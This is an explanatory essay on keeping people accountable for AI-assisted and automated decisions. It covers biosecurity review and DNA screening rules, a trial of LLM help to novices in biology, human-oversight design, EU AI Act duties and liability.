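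The committee may not be able to help her. The policy requires it to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but doesn't require anyone who understands AI. Under the policy, work is potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect a more than trivial likelihood of a harmful outcome. This test is harder to apply if neither the scientist nor the committee can explain why the tool proposed a particular change.

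The July policy mostly leaves out purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that a White House office will convene a group to monitor biological research that uses AI, instead of banning funding for it. The policy does apply when someone proposes to make what a computer designed. This is a reasonable place to check, since a design can't infect anyone until it is made. But it makes it easy for people who only design things to say that somebody will look at their work before anyone makes it, and monitoring the field doesn't establish whether a particular design is safe.

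In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders by suppliers. FAI helped to organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Leaders of American DNA companies signed it too, and a supplier can stop a physical order whichever AI tool the customer used. Both points weaken the cynical view that AI companies are passing responsibility to another industry. OpenAI has also offered up to $50,000 to people who find weaknesses in ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to Legis1. Such efforts are voluntary, so the scientist can't assume that her tool's developer has made any.

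### Rules in transition

The rules for DNA suppliers have changed so often that a scientist could easily be wrong about what her supplier has to do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding, which a presidential order revoked in 2025. The order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, a letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) said it was still unclear whether one existed.

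The November policy only partly ended that uncertainty. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from government-certified suppliers, but the policy won't be fully in force until October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. NTI notes that suppliers serving both kinds of customer may screen everyone, though they aren't required to. Under the July policy, universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees (Baer, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*).

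Britain and the European Union divide the work differently. Both have long required laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms, but those rules mainly address safety rather than misuse. For DNA orders, the British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Because the British guidance is voluntary, a scientist who thinks her supplier has to screen her order is mistaken, even if the supplier does screen it. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a European regulator can ask those developers whether they have done so. Neither American policy provides for this.

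*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That could make the scientist's assumption true in more places.

### Misuse, negligence and ability

If the scientist knows her project is dangerous and signs a false statement to get it funded, she is deliberately obtaining money for a forbidden purpose, whereas signing without thinking is negligent. The July policy can penalise both. She can lose federal funding for up to five years for a deliberately false attestation, or for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly. Her university can lose its funding too, so it has a reason not to rely entirely on her word.

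What proper care requires will sometimes be unclear. Baer points out that the policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result but may allow, after review, research that could "potentially" have one. Two careful scientists could disagree about which category a project falls into. The policy also requires universities to evaluate all their ongoing life-science research but doesn't specify how thoroughly.

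Some people break rules on purpose but mean no harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, an opinion piece, warns about legitimate researchers who ignore rules for transporting biological material because the paperwork slows them down. Like an employee who shares a password, they could say they did it to get the work done.

Most public concern about AI and biology is about misuse, particularly whether a chatbot could give a malicious beginner the skills of a trained scientist. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks representing the kind of skills that worry biosecurity experts. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet,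 while the other half could use the internet without AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

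The AI's advice was often wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* of a later analysis of the participants' conversations. The models also date from mid-2025, and assessments of the far more capable ones released since could supersede this result.

Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the work, so even a better result for the AI would have revealed little about responsibility. The participants were volunteers doing approved tasks under safety supervision, with no obvious moral standard to break. The trial therefore can't show whether an AI tool would make anyone more willing to cause harm or feel less guilty about it. A malicious person needs both the ability and the willingness to cause harm, and an AI could in principle affect either one without the other.

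The trial may be more useful for understanding negligence. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Similarly, a committee member who has never used a design tool might trust it more than a scientist who uses it every day does. If the scientist assumes that the committee will catch the tool's mistakes, and the committee assumes that the tool makes few, neither has much reason to look for them.

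### Are more checks better?

Sharing a decision can make people feel less responsible, and under the American rules at least four parties share this one. But they would have to become very careless before sharing made things worse. Suppose a careful scientist working alone would miss 20% of dangerous projects. If three equally careful people checked independently, all three would miss 0.8% (0.2³). If relying on each other made each of them twice as likely to miss a project, all three would still miss only 6.4%. The three together would do worse than the one scientist only if each missed more than about 58%.

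This is a strong argument for overlapping checks. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) recounts that the International Committee of the Red Cross called such checks a "web of prevention" in 2002. Different parties can also notice different problems. In 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, outside researchers reported a flaw in the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders, and the companies sent out fixes before the researchers published. The suppliers could have checked their own orders diligently for years without finding the flaw.

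The calculation fails if the checks aren't independent. If the university and the funder both rely on the scientist's description of her project, they will repeat her mistake, and the three together will miss the same one project in five that she would have missed alone. The DNA supplier is more independent because it examines the order itself. But it can't tell whether she is competent or whether her committee met, so it can't replace the other checks.

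Checkers also need time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the DNA policy to create an enormous amount of work for universities' biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford says that the federal agency responsible for the screening standards must do a lot quickly and may not get the money. An officer with too many forms to read is in the same position as the health insurer's analyst with 400 alerts.

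Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a set of checks is working. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that American funding for biodefence research grew by billions of dollars after 2001, yet reviewers identified very few worrying projects. The director of the institute that distributed much of the money reportedly said that none of the research funded by the National Institutes of Health had later turned out to be improperly funded or published. Perhaps almost all of it was safe, or perhaps each reviewer saw that the previous one had found nothing and didn't look very hard. Either would explain why reviewers found so little, and the only way to tell which is right is to re-examine projects that everybody passed.

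## Which measures keep people answerable for automated decisions?

A biosafety officer who knows that a colleague may reopen any project she approves has a reason to read the forms properly. But if she has no time to read them, knowing this will only worry her. Measures meant to keep people answerable often fail this way because they remove an excuse without giving people more time or control. Researchers have tested few of these measures directly with current AI tools, so most of the evidence comes from older automation or from decisions made without machines.

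### Saying what you want done

Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated much more when they instructed a machine by turning a dial towards profit than when they wrote rules for it. An interface that made users specify what the machine may do would remove the excuse that the machine chose the method. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis proposed limiting vague, goal-only instructions in fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement, and logging what people delegate. A landlord using a pricing program, for example, might have to enter the largest rent increase he would accept before it set any rents. The log would record his instructions before any tenant complained, but not his intent.

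Requiring users to write rules is only a partial remedy, because about a quarter of the people who wrote them still cheated. It also suits short tasks better, since nobody can list every step of a job that takes an AI agent all day. A user who has to try will probably paste in the same paragraph each time. Developers have little commercial reason to add the extra work because, as Köbis pointed out, a user may give five stars to an AI that helps them cheat without feeling guilty.

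### Leaving the overseer a choice

Faas and colleagues found that drone overseers with only one working button felt less responsible for the crash than overseers who had a choice. Those with one button also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These ratings correspond to the two usual conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control. Faas and colleagues therefore advise that, when oversight is meant to prevent ethical harm, designers help overseers understand the AI's limits and leave them able to stop a bad outcome.

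People overseeing an automated system need options that have a real effect, since even buttons that do nothing may make them feel responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call options without a real effect "pseudo-options". Examples are a broken stop button and actions that the workplace routinely ignores. An unattractive option can still be real, as stopping a production line may be very expensive but save a worker's arm.

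A company can also discourage overseers from overriding a system, even when they have the power to do so. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report for every override may stop overriding the system, especially if they doubt they could explain their reasons well.

### One name for each decision

If three people handle a suspension of benefits, each can leave the checking to the others. Naming one of them as the owner of the decision is supposed to prevent this, but it establishes only who must answer. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability more broadly, by asking "who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with what consequences.

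The evidence for making one named person responsible for a decision is indirect. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, participants who believed they were the only listener sought help faster than those who believed others were listening too. But a named person still has colleagues to rely on, and those colleagues may take less care once the decision is officially someone else's.

The owner also needs the power to change what she answers for. Otherwise, naming her only determines in advance who will be the moral crumple zone. The benefits officer can reasonably own the decision to suspend one family's payments if she has time to read the file. Her manager sets the score at which the software flags a family, so he should be named as the owner of that decision instead of her.

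### Having to explain yourself

Employers can also tell people in advance that they will have to justify how they made a decision. This is meant to counter inattention as well as excuses. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that such demands can reduce biases in judgement, leave them unchanged or make them worse. The demands work best when people learn about them before forming an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares how people reached their decision and hasn't revealed its own views.

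That last condition matters because guessing what the audience wants is easier than thinking the decision through. If the insurer's analyst knows that her manager likes a short queue, she can please him by closing alerts. If she doesn't know what the questioner thinks, she has to anticipate several objections, perhaps including one about the unfamiliar laptop. If she has already closed the alert, she is more likely to put her effort into defending herself. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that people also need to respect the audience.

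In Skitka's flight simulation, participants who expected to justify themselves made fewer automation errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes misled them, described in *Automation Bias*, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it had been imposed, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already expect an inquiry after any mistake, so the experimenters' demand added little. However, the researchers made the second comparison after the fact, and a conscientious pilot may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking.

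People at work usually know what the person they answer to prefers. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, staged a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Similarly, an analyst may hesitate to write that an AI tool keeps making mistakes if they answer to the director who bought it.

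Employers also have to decide whether to judge people by process (did she open the login record?) or by outcome (did an intruder get in?). Judging by outcome can be unfair to people who couldn't have known better, and it may lead people to manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. People judged by process can put their effort into looking rigorous.

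Holding people accountable for both process and accuracy may work better than either alone. In the forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both made better forecasts than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy. Accuracy may be harder to judge for alerts, because a company may never learn that it closed a genuine one, while a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong.

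Pressure can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. An analyst who is terrified of missing an intruder can escalate every alert. She will miss nothing, but her colleagues will have to sort the real threats from the false alarms. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources among the drawbacks that researchers have linked to accountability.

### Showing the people affected

The benefits officer's screen could show, next to the fraud score, that the family has three children and owes rent on Friday. That would make it harder for her to think of them only as a "high-risk case". The nearest evidence comes from the shock experiments, in which people showed more restraint when the victim was described in humanising terms or when they could see the victim. None of those experiments involved software.

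The effect might wear off, as it did for the execution team member who was no longer disturbed by the third or fourth death. Personal details also make prejudice possible, since an officer who sees a name or a photograph may become kinder to some families and harsher to others. It isn't clear what to show the insurer's analyst, because no one name or photograph can represent half a million customers. A note that the server holds medical files would at least show her what is at stake.

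### Training, penalties and owning up

In *Examining employee security violations*, Herath, Yim and colleagues (2018) surveyed employees of six large multinational organisations in Korea. Employees who were more aware of the security policy were less inclined to excuse breaking it, and training was linked to greater awareness. Employees who expected certain and swift penalties also made fewer excuses, but the severity of the penalties made no difference.

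Since this was a survey, people who already respected the rules may have paid more attention in training. D'Arcy and colleagues found that employees who thought the rules were complicated accepted more excuses, so training that mainly adds rules could make things worse.

The finding about penalties conflicts with the common advice to let staff report mistakes without punishment. Suppose the analyst realises she closed the wrong alert. The intruder won't copy the files for another nine days, so reporting the mistake could still protect them. If she expects certain and swift punishment, she has a good reason not to report it. But if no one is ever punished, a colleague who noticed a forged login record and didn't bother to report it has little reason to change.

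American aviation has had a compromise since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The regulator can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An employer could adapt this by promising not to punish honest, promptly reported mistakes, while still requiring an explanation. It would keep swift and certain penalties for concealment and misuse. Herath and colleagues didn't test a threat this narrow, so it might discourage fewer excuses than the one they tested.

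### Meaningful human control

A company could adopt all of these measures and still run a system that ignores what matters to people. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader standard in 2018, which they called meaningful human control. It applies to the machine together with the people and rules around it, and has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
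- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The insurer wants to protect medical files, so the system fails the tracking condition if its tool rates a strange login the same whether the server holds medical files or canteen menus. It fails the tracing condition if the vendor's engineers understand only the tool, the manager understands only the network, and the analyst understands neither. A system can also fail just one condition. A crude tool that ignores the files fails tracking even if a manager fully understands it, and an excellent tool that protects them fails tracing if nobody at the company could explain why it works.

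Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) uses this to support the reply to Matthias that people who deploy a machine can be to blame for what it does. On this view, the more urgent problem is that people stop experiencing the machine's results as their own. Khomkhunsorn proposes the tracing condition as a remedy because it requires somebody to understand that others may blame them.

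An organisation could nominally meet the tracing condition by sending a manager on a course. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons a system must respond to. If the insurer's directors want a cheap night shift and its customers want privacy, a tool could meet the condition by responding perfectly to the directors.

### The European Union's rules

The AI Act legally requires some of these measures for systems it classes as high-risk. That probably includes software that helps decide who keeps public benefits, but not a tool for rating security alerts.

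Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office therefore can't meet the duty by giving the job to someone who isn't allowed to overrule the software.

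Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law singles out this psychological problem when others, such as exhaustion, also make people worse at oversight. A more serious doubt is whether awareness helps. Skitka reports in *Automation* that participants in the gauge experiment Cummings described knew that the automated aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. They even underestimated the aid, judging its directives about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among participants who had no aid.

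Participants who had the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it), so removing it would not have solved the problem. But employers who rely on telling staff about automation bias are unlikely to reduce it much.

Neither article applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, courts will have to decide what "effective" oversight means, since Article 14 requires only measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

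### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend buying a doubtful tool by promising that a person will check it. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him, and officials blamed the investigators' work.

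Green would rather regulate the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. A benefits office, for example, might have to test its officers on files with deliberately wrong fraud flags and publish how many of those flags they caught.

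Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. They propose that an overseer needs four things: enough power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which a very dull job or a lack of sleep can take away), and the intention to reduce risk. An inspector could check at least some of these. Intentions are harder to check, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

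On their account, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible. An officer with ten seconds per file could therefore argue that she wasn't responsible for the errors, because her employer never gave her a chance to know about them. That is a useful defence against the scapegoating Green describes, but the same reasoning too easily excuses an officer who lacks the knowledge only because she never bothered to read the manual.

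An agency can use the four conditions to identify jobs in which an overseer can't meet them. If a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or the workload leaves no time to read, the agency shouldn't count the overseer as a safeguard. Green and Sterz et al. would probably agree on that much, but the conditions don't establish that ordinary staff can meet them for a whole shift, which Green doubts.

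### Who should pay?

Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, can also change behaviour before any harm occurs, because people and companies want to avoid paying.

| Who is liable | What the threat could improve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Her own care and honesty | She can't change the tool or the workload, couldn't pay for a large breach, and has a reason to hide mistakes |
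| The deployer | Staffing, training and the choice of tool | It may not know how the tool fails, and may punish staff to look strict |
| The developer | Testing, warnings and design | It can't see how every customer uses the tool, and may use contracts to pass the risk back |

In the interview, Köbis assigned responsibility to the user and the developer, and also blamed designs that make it easy to give vague instructions. For the insurer's breach, the insurer itself, as the deployer, seems the best party to pay first, because it chose the tool and set the 72 seconds, and its customers know where to find it. If the vendor hid a flaw, the insurer could then sue the vendor. Personal liability makes more sense for an analyst who took a bribe than for one who was tired.

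European law already makes companies liable for some of the harm their automated systems cause. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation from the company that controls their data, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. But an infringement of privacy isn't enough for a claim under the directive, so it would do more for a patient injured by a faulty AI-controlled drug pump than for an insurance customer whose privacy was infringed.

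Making several parties jointly liable gives the victim a better chance of being compensated. It could also lead each party to hope that another will take the necessary care, so a court still has to work out what each party could have prevented.

### Redesigning one click

Suppose the analyst's manager at the insurer writes a rule that lets the tool close 250 of the night's 400 alerts by itself, but never one about a server that holds medical files. The rule has his name on it, and he answers to the directors for the alerts the tool closes under it. The analyst has a little over three minutes for each of the remaining 150 alerts, and she is responsible for every one she closes.

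When the alert about the backup account appears at 2:40 a.m., her screen shows the login record and a note that the server holds customers' medical files, but hides the tool's rating until she has entered her own first impression. Sterz and colleagues mention this order as a way to keep a system's output from biasing people's judgement, although having to think first also seems to make people like the system less.

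To close an alert that an automated tool has rated harmless, a reviewer has to write a sentence naming the evidence she relied on, and the tool's rating doesn't count. Escalating the alert also takes a sentence, so disagreeing with the tool is no more work than agreeing. If she runs out of time, she marks the alert unread and it goes to her manager, who can then tell that nobody checked it.

The next day, a reviewer from another team reopens a random tenth of the closed alerts, 25 closed by the tool and up to 15 by the analyst. The analyst knew before her shift that the reviewer would check whether the evidence available at the time supported each decision. She did not know which alerts the reviewer would pick or what the reviewer thinks of the tool. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found that people cheated by larger amounts when a machine checked them under ambiguous rules, so the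 insurer has reason to publish the criteria and use a human reviewer.

Sampling is a poor way to catch one particular intruder. If one in fifty of the tool's closures is wrong, it makes five mistakes a night, and the sample has only a 10% chance of including any given one. The chance of including at least one mistake is about 41% on a single night and nearly 98% over seven nights. Within a week, a competent reviewer would almost certainly discover that the manager's rule lets real problems through, and he could reopen everything it had closed. In the original story, that would have left two days before the theft, but an intruder could act in fewer than nine days.

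Forty reviews at six minutes each take four hours. If the manager gives them to someone who already has a full day's work, that person will soon sign off on them without really checking. The analyst could also paste the same sentence under every alert, or have an AI write the reasons for her. The reviewer would probably notice the pasted sentence, but might not notice when an AI has written a fluent reason for a decision the analyst never really made.

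The manager will also be tempted to widen his rule when the queue grows, because letting the tool close more alerts is the easiest way to shorten it. He can still do that, but the log will show the date, his name and the reason he gave.
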